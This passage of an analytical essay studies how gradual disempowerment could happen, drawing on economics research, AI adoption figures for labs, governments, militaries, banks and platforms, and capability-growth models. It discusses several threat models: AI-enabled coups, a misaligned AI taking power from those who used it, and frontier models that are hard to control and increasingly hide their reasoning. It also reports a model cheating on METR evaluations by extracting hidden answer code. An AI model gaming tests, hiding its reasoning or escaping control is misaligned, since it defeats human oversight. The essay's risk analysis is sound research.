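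### Where the weights could come from

Influence has no agreed unit, but economists have measured how much large firms matter to the rest of the economy. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, asked why the ups and downs of individual firms don't simply cancel out. If an economy had a million firms of equal size, and each firm's output typically varied by 12% a year for its own reasons, total output would vary by only

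12% / √1,000,000 = 0.012%.

Firm sizes in real economies are much less equal. On average, the 100 largest American firms outside the oil industry had sales equal to 29% of GDP, and the top 50 had 24%. With the actual sizes of American firms in 2008, the same calculation gives 0.63%, about fifty times as much. Gabaix found that events specific to the top 100 firms could explain about a third of the variation in US output growth.

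Gabaix weights each firm by its sales divided by GDP. If a retailer with sales equal to 2% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, the whole economy becomes about 0.2% more productive. These weights add up to more than 100%, because the value of flour counts once when the mill sells it and again in the price of bread. They measure how much a firm's fortunes affect the economy, which isn't quite the same as how much its managers can steer the economy.

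Corporate ownership is closer to what we want to measure. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) traced who owned 43,060 transnational corporations in 2007, including ownership through other companies. In the paper's main model, a majority shareholder has full control. If you own 51% of a company that owns 51% of another, you own only about 26% of the second company but control all of it. Chains like this make control much more concentrated than wealth. Just 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the value of all these corporations, and a tightly connected group of 147 corporations held nearly 40%.

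Three-quarters of that group were financial firms, and economists disagree about how much such firms try to direct the companies they own. Vitali and colleagues argue only that the largest holders could exert considerable control, and they note that no study has shown whether the group ever acted together. If a large fund manager let AI decide how to vote its shares, AI would gain some influence over thousands of companies that had never adopted it. A survey of firms would miss this influence, which Vitali and colleagues' method can reveal.

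Neither study covers ministries, armies or social media platforms, and there is no obvious way to add an army's influence to a search engine's. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. That measure doesn't require ranking the companies, although someone still has to decide which decisions are major. Researchers could also calculate influence-weighted adoption separately for the economy, the state and the media, trying several sets of weights for each to see whether the conclusion changes.

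### Sorting the channels

People have implicit control over institutions because institutions need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Some of these needs would end only if much of the economy came to rely on AI, while others could end if just a few institutions did.

| What people would lose | Who would have to rely on AI |
|---|---|
| Wages | Employers of a large share of workers |
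| Power as consumers | The same employers, since most people's spending depends on wages |
| Power as taxpayers | Enough businesses to shift the tax base from wages to AI profits |
| Soldiers' power to refuse orders | The army |
| Officials' power over national policy | A few central ministries |
| Officials' power over individual cases | Thousands of local offices |
| Control over which news and ideas spread | A few platforms |
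| A culture that depends on people to survive | Much of society |

A general fall in wages is the part of slow failure that most clearly needs broad adoption. If ten American companies with 100,000 employees each replaced all of them with AI, a million people would lose their jobs, less than 1% of the workforce. Most other employers would still need workers and would have to pay them. However, AI could replace many workers without being adopted by many firms. Fewer than 1% of American firms employ more than half of the workforce, so wages could fall widely while most small firms still used little AI.

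Consumers would lose power mainly by losing wages. Even if their incomes didn't fall, they could lose some power by letting a few companies' shopping agents choose what they buy. Many people would have to use the agents, but only a few companies would need to decide how the agents choose.

A state could stop depending on ordinary people's taxes if AI companies paid most of its taxes. Even if only a few very profitable companies paid them, their profits would have to come from customers throughout the economy. A small country could be an exception, much like an oil state, if it hosted an AI company that earned its money abroad. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He thinks ordinary people's influence rests more on what they can do if the government ignores them, such as striking, rebelling or not being there to do the work. If he is right, they would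 lose more influence if the state no longer needed them as soldiers than if it no longer needed their taxes.

Automating the army can end a government's need for its people's support, even if every shop and factory still employs human workers. Human soldiers can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues add that a government that badly mistreats the people they come from risks being overthrown or finding that nobody will defend it. An obedient automated force would remove both restraints. It might not have to be large. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

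For officials, the answer depends on which part of their work AI takes over. If politicians come to depend on AI to draft and explain laws, adoption by a few ministries and a parliamentary drafting office could be enough to affect a whole country. But officials also influence how the state treats people in individual cases, and this power is spread across benefits offices, police stations and schools. The state would keep needing those officials until most of these offices had reorganized around AI.

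Some cultural changes also need only a few adopters. A platform can change which posts everyone sees by changing its ranking system, without any user deciding to adopt AI. *Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalized political debate, changed election results and weakened trust in institutions, all within a decade and with fairly primitive AI. It supports this with a 2014 book chapter, which is thin evidence for such a large claim. Still, a few companies can change what billions of people see much more easily than they can change how those people work.

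However, a few platforms can't end culture's dependence on people. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them or lost out to less harmful ones. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that cultures have had to keep people economically productive. That limit would disappear only once AI had replaced most human labor, so the most extreme cultural outcomes still require broad adoption.

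The channels also affect one another. *Memetic Capture* predicts that a distorted culture would produce bad politics and bad regulation, which would speed up AI adoption. A few platforms could therefore start a process that eventually reached the whole economy. Economic losses could also make a few institutions more powerful. If a government supported people whose wages had disappeared, they would depend on it far more than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this a "shifted burden." In the formula, the government's weight would rise even if it handed no more decisions to AI.

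### Why powerful institutions may be slow

The case for worrying about a few adopters assumes that they could adopt AI much faster than everyone else, but many powerful institutions are large, old and slow. The US Army spent twelve years replacing its fitness test (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, write that many large organizations, including the Pentagon, have impressive AI pilot projects that "refuse to scale." An article in War on the Rocks warns that military adoption could stay confined to a handful of offices.

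Large organizations can use AI more than small ones do. A Brookings study that Fortune (2026) summarized found that five large agencies accounted for more than half of the US government's reported uses of AI over three years. Eleven small agencies accounted for 2% in 2025. But large agencies do more of everything, and a count of uses doesn't show how many decisions an agency has handed over to AI.

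The political scientist Michael Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory" tries to explain why some militaries adopt a new way of fighting and others don't. According to a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the theory holds that adoption depends mainly on how much money an innovation requires ("financial intensity") and how much capacity for change an institution needs to use it ("organizational capital"). Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but required little reorganization, so a rich state could adopt them without changing how the rest of its forces fought. Suicide bombing was cheap but required a great deal of organizational change. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had succeeded with older methods, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

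Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to change how they fought. Britain's navy invented them in 1918, but its admirals valued battleships and at first used the planes mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Many other countries found it better to build submarines and anti-ship missiles that could threaten carriers.

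*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applied the theory to AI. Training advanced systems takes a lot of computing power, but a finished program is cheap to copy, especially if civilian companies have already developed it. Horowitz expected the organizational change required to vary much more. An army can adopt a program that analyzes drone video fairly easily because it doesn't threaten anyone important, whereas a pilotless aircraft threatens the pilots, who dominate the US Air Force. His example of bureaucratic resistance is the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers autonomously.

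The easiest uses of AI leave an army dependent on people. An army can use AI to analyze video and still need soldiers, who can refuse orders. To stop needing them, it has to make the kind of change its own officers have most reason to resist. Soldiers may therefore keep their implicit control longer than the army's general enthusiasm for AI suggests.

Rulers may be able to avoid that resistance by building a new automated force alongside the old army, as manufacturers built new factories around electric motors instead of converting old ones. Horowitz thinks autocrats, who don't trust their people, have especially strong reason to rely less on human soldiers. War could also shorten the delay. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists eight kinds of barriers to military AI, from cultural inertia to testing requirements, and expects a total war with a country such as China to lower most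 of them. But some technical and industrial problems would remain, and the army would still have to redesign its training, supply lines and plans for fighting.

Rivals can also attack the AI systems that early adopters rely on. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare." An army that had dismissed most of its soldiers would have less to fall back on if such tricks worked.

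AI companies are more likely than ministries or armies to adopt AI quickly. Horowitz uses an organization's age as a sign of how hard it is to change, while critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size is a better sign. The choice makes little difference for ministries and armies, since most are both old and large. Leading AI companies are young and employ far fewer people than a major army, so by either measure they should be easier to reorganize around AI.

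### Automated institutions in a human economy

Even an institution without employees would need supplies. An automated army would depend on people to mine metals, make chips, repair power lines and drive trucks, at least until AI and robots did that work too. Horowitz argues that no country can keep military superiority for long without an economy to support it. *Engines of Power* gives the example of Russia, which pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but had too weak an electrical industry to make full use of military electrification.

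Modern drones have the same weakness. Steckler reports that to mass-produce autonomous drones, the United States would need far more manufacturing capacity and would have to replace Chinese components for which no substitutes yet exist. Workers in the drone factories would have some of the leverage that soldiers had lost, because a government that needed the drones couldn't completely ignore the people making them.

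But workers' leverage takes effect much more slowly. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd changes the outcome at once. A strike at a drone factory might not matter until the army ran short of drones, and the strikers would have to organize while the government still had plenty to use against them. Mowshowitz notes that past dictators had to keep their people alive and able to produce, but within those limits could ignore what their people wanted.

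A few adopters could take away most people's political influence, but while the economy depends on human workers, they would still need many of those people alive and at work. The most extreme outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which humans can no longer secure what they need to live, would therefore require AI to replace people in much of the economy.

### Rule by a few people

If a president commands an automated army that obeys every order, he keeps his influence while nearly everyone else loses theirs. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes such a danger, where a small group uses AI to seize power. A head of state might have military AI trained to obey him rather than the law, or a company might secretly make its AI systems loyal to its executives. 80,000 Hours discusses both possibilities, along with the risk that someone hacks the military's AI.

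This outcome differs from slow failure because a few humans stay in control. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper by Kulveit and colleagues argued that the trends it describes are more likely to concentrate power in a few humans, or in openly misaligned AI, than to disempower humanity completely. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, said in *New 80k problem profile* that she wished people better understood the relative importance of power grabs and gradual disempowerment.

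Influence-weighted adoption doesn't measure whether people have lost control of an institution. Suppose AI makes 80% of an army's decisions. In one country, the generals set the aims and can reverse any decision, while in another they no longer understand the system well enough to overrule it. Both armies have the same score, but only the second army's commanders have lost power. Researchers would also have to find out whether anyone in the institution could still change the outcome.

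Most citizens might not notice the difference at first, since they would have little influence in either country. It could matter more later, because rulers die, quarrel and sometimes change their minds, which gives people some chance of recovering their influence. But 80,000 Hours warns that rulers would probably use AI to entrench themselves, so the harm could last a very long time. It also points out that no institution today makes all of the important decisions, so seizing one wouldn't give someone control of everything. Even the largest companies each earn less than 1% of world GDP.

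Rule by a few people could also turn into a loss of human control. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who used AI to take over a country would have to trust the AI during the attempt and couldn't easily use other humans to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself.

Competition could have the same effect without any misaligned AI if, as Mowshowitz expects, owners who supervise their AI closely lose out to those who don't. A dictator with no serious rivals could keep reviewing important decisions, even if this slowed the government. An army facing a rival that fights at machine speed would have much less time for review. Early adoption by a few institutions therefore seems more likely to produce rule by a few people at first. Those people would probably find it hardest to stay in control where their institutions compete directly, as armies and AI companies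 do.

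## How far the most influential institutions rely on AI

To calculate influence-weighted adoption, researchers would need to know what share of its decisions each powerful institution has handed to AI. Armies and ministries don't publish that figure. They mostly publish evidence of use, such as how many employees have access to a chatbot. Reliance is harder to observe because it depends on how badly the institution would manage without AI. Reliance also differs from authority, which an AI system has over a decision if its output takes effect unless someone intervenes. A minister could rely heavily on an AI adviser that has no authority. An AI system can also have authority without being relied on, as when a spam filter controls which emails reach an office that could do without it.

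### AI companies

In the S-1 it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), engineers' code output had also risen 45-fold.

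The 90% figure depends on what counts as code. Amodei had already said in 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared code. Counting all useful code, including scripts that people run once and discard, would have brought the share closer to 90%. If the new figure covers only merged code, AI's share has nearly doubled since then. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic itself has warned that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, so the 45-fold figure is a poor measure of it.

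An engineer could also let Claude write nearly every line of code and still decide what the code is for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is therefore more informative. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Based on ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

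If Anthropic's own models simply overestimated how much of the work Claude led, they should have done so in February too. People led nearly all the work then, and the models put Claude's share below 1%, so they wrongly credited Claude with at most about 1% of the work. That error rate would have had to rise enormously to explain the August figure, which could have happened if Anthropic had changed the models doing the rating or if it had become harder to tell who was leading.

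The cutoff for "led" may matter more. Suppose raters score each project from 0 (all human) to 10 (all AI) and count a score of 6 or more as led by AI. If every project's score rose by just one point, three-quarters of them from 4 to 5 and the rest from 5 to 6, the share led by AI would go from zero to 25%.

To measure reliance, we would like to know how much Anthropic would slow down without Claude. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with AI responsible for about 80% of the speedup, allows a rough answer. The estimate covers only well-defined tasks. METR's team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the earlier pace was 1, AI accounts for 0.8 of the current pace of 2. Switching it off would therefore cost

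0.8 × (2 − 1) / 2 = 40% of the current pace.

METR's estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks. If AI's share of the acceleration is still 80%, losing Claude would reduce the pace by between 7% and 52%. Including other companies' models lowers the estimated pace to 1.4 times the earlier one and the loss to 23%. The immediate loss could be larger, because engineers would have to return to methods they had abandoned. Still, Anthropic relies heavily on AI but could function without it, since on the central estimate it would improve its models slightly faster than it used to, even without Claude.

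People still hold formal authority at Anthropic. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. But these people have strong reasons to hand more work to AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and says the company claims in its investor filing that it will lose to rivals without it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this same competitive pressure.

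Human attention is one of the main limits on further reliance. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that people's capacity to review code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. AI's judgment is also a limit, but it is improving. When Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

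### Models that stay inside the company

The most capable AI may never reach outside customers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. More than two dozen sources told Axios about these debates and described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

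When AI developers use their own models, they avoid most of the barriers that outside customers face. A bank has to wait until the developer turns a model into a product. Then, as Amodei described, lawyers, a security team and several layers of management have to approve it. The developer's researchers can start using the model while colleagues are still testing it, without a contract and without sending confidential records to another company. They can also ask the people who built the model about its faults. Most of their work is already on computers, so they can quickly rebuild it around the model. Fewer laws also apply. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service.

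If AI developers kept their best models internal, outside adoption would also be harder to interpret. A ministry that doesn't use the best AI might be unable to buy it rather than slow to adopt it.

AI companies need to trust a model even to use it internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. Some insiders think companies should stop training new models entirely. Axios's sources say the most advanced models have begun to get better at hiding their reasoning. If this continues, a lack of trust could limit how much AI companies rely on their models before a lack of ability does.

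A company that keeps its work secret can rely on AI without outsiders finding out how much. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has large gaps, because Anthropic didn't want the evidence to help competitors.

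Outsiders also get information late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months after that date. OpenAI has begun to release comparable information in *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how much its staff use AI agents, how that use compares with the cost of human labor, and where the agents still perform unevenly.

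### Governments

The US government publishes an annual list of its civilian AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses across 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 105% growth, but only because it uses a lower total for 2024.

Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it included research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the 69% increase falls to about 50%.

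The list also leaves out a lot of everyday use. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use off-the-shelf commercial AI instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. More than three-quarters of the largest agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, so chatbot use is probably widespread.

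The closest measure of reliance is the number of "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the main basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Agencies reported 445 of these, or 12.3% of all uses. Of all uses with a known status, nearly 60% were pilots or not yet in operation, and agencies had retired about 9%. If the same percentages apply to high-impact uses, only about 140 were in full operation.

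That number could be far too low, because an agency can avoid the label by arguing that AI only informs a human decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, calls the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow." Agencies put 110 other uses in a new category for those they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. They also removed the high-risk label from 32 uses that had it in 2024, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of those cases, they said AI wasn't the principal basis for the decision.

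Clerks may treat a system as the decision-maker even when it is officially an adviser, as they did in Polish job centers. Better records could help show when this happens, but more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing risks.

A few uses affect the kinds of official power that matter for slow failure. About half of the Social Security Administration's AI uses (17) support public services and benefits processing. Its staff are the closest American equivalent to the clerks in the imaginary benefits office. One agency in the health department uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs. A president who wanted to check thousands of documents for compliance once needed many officials, any of whom could work slowly or ignore violations. AI can weaken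 that form of implicit control even if it makes no final decisions about grants.

Brookings' interviews and data suggest several reasons why adoption isn't faster. Officials are wary of risk, and the government has trouble hiring. Since 2016, fewer than 3% of its technical job listings have explicitly mentioned AI skills, and it recently cut many of its new hires. Contractors take part in 72% of fully deployed uses, so slow procurement can delay much of the government's adoption. Agencies also start planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so the AI they plan to buy may be out of date by the time the year starts.

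This last problem counts against the coupled hypothesis. Better models may be easier to adopt, but rapid improvement can also make a pilot project obsolete before an agency expands it, which gives officials a reason to wait.

British audits have found similar delays. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in late 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in March 2025 that outdated computer systems, poor data and a shortage of digital skills were holding back the government's use of AI. An estimated 28% of central government systems were outdated. The Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance benefit payments, but officials make the final decision.

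### Armed forces

Military use is harder to count, because the US inventory excludes the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened a website with commercial chatbots to its roughly three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. That figure counts the people with access and doesn't show how much they rely on the chatbots. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military also used Claude, through the software company Palantir, to help attack Venezuela and capture President Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear whether the operation would have gone differently without Claude.

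Militaries let machines make some decisions long before modern AI. Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx gun, which in automatic mode can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an operator's approval, because a person would often be too slow to save the ship. More recently, Ukrainian forces have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In both cases, a person still decides when to turn on the system or launch the drone.

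Choosing human targets is a more consequential use. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the magazine's account is right, officers had the authority to approve strikes but relied on AI for most of the judgment about whom to target.

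This distinction matters for the statements made after Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control." An officer who approves targets after 20 seconds is involved in the decision, so even a binding agreement would need to define involvement much more precisely. Existing US policy has a similar weakness. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation.

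Suppliers can also limit the military's reliance on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough to control such weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute involved both AI's capability and the terms of its use. A less cautious supplier could drop the restrictions, but that wouldn't make the AI more reliable.

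### Finance

Banks handed some decisions to software years ago. When a customer pays by card, an automated system usually approves or declines the payment in well under a second. Trading firms let algorithms place orders within limits that people set in advance. Upstart, an American lending platform, has reported that it arranges more than 90% of its loans without human involvement on its side.

Surveys can make autonomous use of AI look rare. In 2024, the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of financial firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses were fully autonomous. In another 24% of uses, the AI could make decisions on its own but involved people in critical or ambiguous cases.

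However, a count of uses doesn't show how many decisions each one involves. A bank might have 50 AI systems, one of which screens ten million payments a day on its own, while each of the others helps employees with 1,000 decisions a day. The autonomous system would account for 2% of the uses but 99.5% of the decisions. Few of those payments matter much individually, so the system's influence would be well above 2% and well below 99.5%.

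The bank also can't go back to having clerks check payments, because no workforce could examine ten million of them quickly enough for customers waiting at a checkout. For this task, the bank has reached full institutional integration, and its former clerks have already lost their implicit control.

Larger financial decisions still involve people. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business said it would stop using outside firms for advice on shareholder votes in the United States. It planned to use its own AI platform to analyze data from more than 3,000 company meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. If the managers nearly always follow these recommendations, the platform's output will in effect determine the votes, even though the platform has no formal authority over them.

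Firms in the British survey named data protection as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. Their main concern apart from regulation was whether models were safe and robust. They have reason to be careful about speed. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Staff had the authority to stop the program but couldn't find the fault in time.

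### Media platforms

Social media platforms have given software more authority than any other institution considered here has. On a large platform, a ranking system sets the order of the posts each user sees. It makes billions of these choices a day, far too many for human editors, and they take effect immediately.

Social media companies are also automating content moderation and risk reviews. TikTok said in 2025 that automated systems identified and removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its internal reviews of the risks of new features, according to documents that NPR obtained that year, though Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions. These reviews matter more than the removal of a single post because they help determine how the platform will treat all its users.

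Executives still decide what the ranking system should reward. In 2018, for instance, Facebook changed its system to favor posts from friends and family over those from publishers. Users and journalists had little say. Power was concentrated in a few people at the company, but humans still had control because those people could make the change and could have reversed it.

The limits of AI's ability and procurement do little to restrain automated ranking, and law has a limited effect. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding users' appeals against moderation solely by automated means, and the largest platforms must offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither rule requires a person to approve what the software recommends.

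### Where these institutions are ahead

AI companies clearly rely on AI more than the wider economy does, and their lead is recent. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, while the earlier rough estimate for the American economy put reliance between 0.4% and 4%. The two figures measure different things, but even the highest estimate for the economy is less than a sixth of Anthropic's figure.

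Governments are ahead of companies mainly in giving staff access to AI. Most large US agencies have given their staff chatbots, but so have many large companies, and most of the AI uses in the government's inventory aren't yet in operation. The inventory contains no evidence that the civilian government has reorganized itself around AI faster than big business has. Too much about armies is secret to make a similar comparison, except in tasks like missile defense, where armies are decades ahead.

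Banks and platforms are ahead in giving software authority to act, though the systems are often fairly simple. They let software act alone when decisions are too numerous or too fast for people and mistakes are usually easy to correct. Missile defense also requires fast decisions. Its mistakes can be fatal, but navies accept that risk because waiting for a person could mean losing the ship. In all these tasks, institutions adopted automation because people couldn't do the work in time, so the slow adoption of AI in government offices is a poor guide to how quickly such tasks are automated.

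People still formally decide which model to train, when to go to war and what a feed should reward, and these decisions are few enough for people to make. AI is more likely to gain influence over them through advice than through formal authority. An inventory of AI systems would record such advice as ordinary chatbot use, if at all.

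## How capable AI would be when slow failure begins

Ministers and executives may not rely on AI for their biggest decisions for another decade. If they start then, the AI they use will probably be much more capable than today's. Slow adoption therefore affects both when people begin to lose influence and how capable AI is at that point.

The AI that slow failure requires is different from the AI that would exist at the time, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a model that can decide claims as well as a clerk appears in 2027, and benefits offices and similar institutions finish rebuilding themselves around AI in 2032. If the 2027 model was good enough to cause slow failure, its capability is the threshold capability. The prevailing capability is that of the best model in 2032. The argument that chatbots are too weak to disempower anyone is about the threshold, and it doesn't imply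 that the AI of 2032 will be weak. The offices may still be running something close to the 2027 model, but if they rent their AI from a vendor, they could switch to the 2032 model very quickly.

### A simple model of the lag

Suppose AI reaches the threshold, institutions take another L months to rely on it, and capability doubles every d months. The lag then contains L/d doublings, so

prevailing capability = threshold capability × 2^(L/d).

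If d is 9, a two-year lag contains about 2.7 doublings, so prevailing capability is about 6 times the threshold. With a five-year lag, it is about 100 times the threshold, and with a 20-year lag, about 100 million times.

The last figure is hard to take literally. If the threshold AI could do a task that takes a person one working week, the formula implies that AI 20 years later could do one that takes a person two million years, and it is unclear what such a task would be. The formula is more useful for showing how sensitive the answer is to its inputs. For example, halving the doubling time squares the multiple, as does doubling the lag.

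### Finding a real doubling time

The best-known measure of AI progress that comes in doublings is METR's "time horizon." METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it corresponds to what a new hire, rather than an employee who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

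In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

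Other abilities improve more slowly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. On 43 benchmarks, the best models had a horizon of only about three minutes, which had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The choice of measure makes an enormous difference to the multiple:

| Measure | Doubling time | 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 20-year lag |
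|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without written reasoning | 12 months | 4 | 32 | 1 million |
| The example above | 9 months | 6 | 100 | 100 million |
| METR's tasks since 2019 | 196 days | 13 | 640 | 170 billion |
| METR's tasks, late 2026 | 3.6 months | 100 | 100,000 | 10^20 |

A model with twice the time horizon isn't twice as capable in any general sense, so even the modest-looking entries need careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

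Long horizons are also hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours when counting cheating as failure, but over 270 hours when counting it as success. The difference is more than four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the latest rate.

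The lag model uses only the doubling time, though, which is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. These errors could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but they changed the doubling time always by less than 10%. The true doubling time could still be different if the people who tried the harder tasks were also better at them.

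Even a reliable estimate of the past rate may predict the future rate poorly. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, the table's bottom row is too low. If progress slows, all the rows could be far too high, especially for long lags.

The most serious problem is that running a ministry isn't much like METR's software tasks. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work, since METR now rates the best test designs "borderline above the bar" instead of "clearly below the bar," but nobody can turn those labels into a doubling time.

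Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes a stronger version of this objection, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best AI in September would complete 26.7-hour tasks. For the work OpenAI's employees actually give to AI, the company's central estimate was about 12 minutes, at an 80% success rate. Naam finds that this gap is growing. Part of the growth might come from employees giving better models harder work, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. For institutions that need AI to do messy work reliably, AI may therefore reach the threshold later than METR's chart suggests, and the length of tasks it can complete may double more slowly.

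### If better AI shortens the lag

The formula treats the lag as fixed, whereas the coupled hypothesis predicts that better AI makes it shorter. Suppose institutions would need L months to integrate the threshold AI if it never improved, and each doubling of capability also doubles the speed of the remaining work. After t months, the work goes 2^(t/d) times as fast as at the start. The amount done in the first T months is then

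(d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1).

The institutions finish when this equals L, so

2^(T/d) = 1 + (L × ln 2) / d.

The left side is the multiple we want. It now rises in proportion to L instead of exponentially. With d still at 9 months, the results are:

| Time needed if AI never improved | Multiple with a fixed lag | Time actually taken | Multiple with a shrinking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 | 14 months | 2.8 |
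| 5 years | 100 | 22 months | 5.6 |
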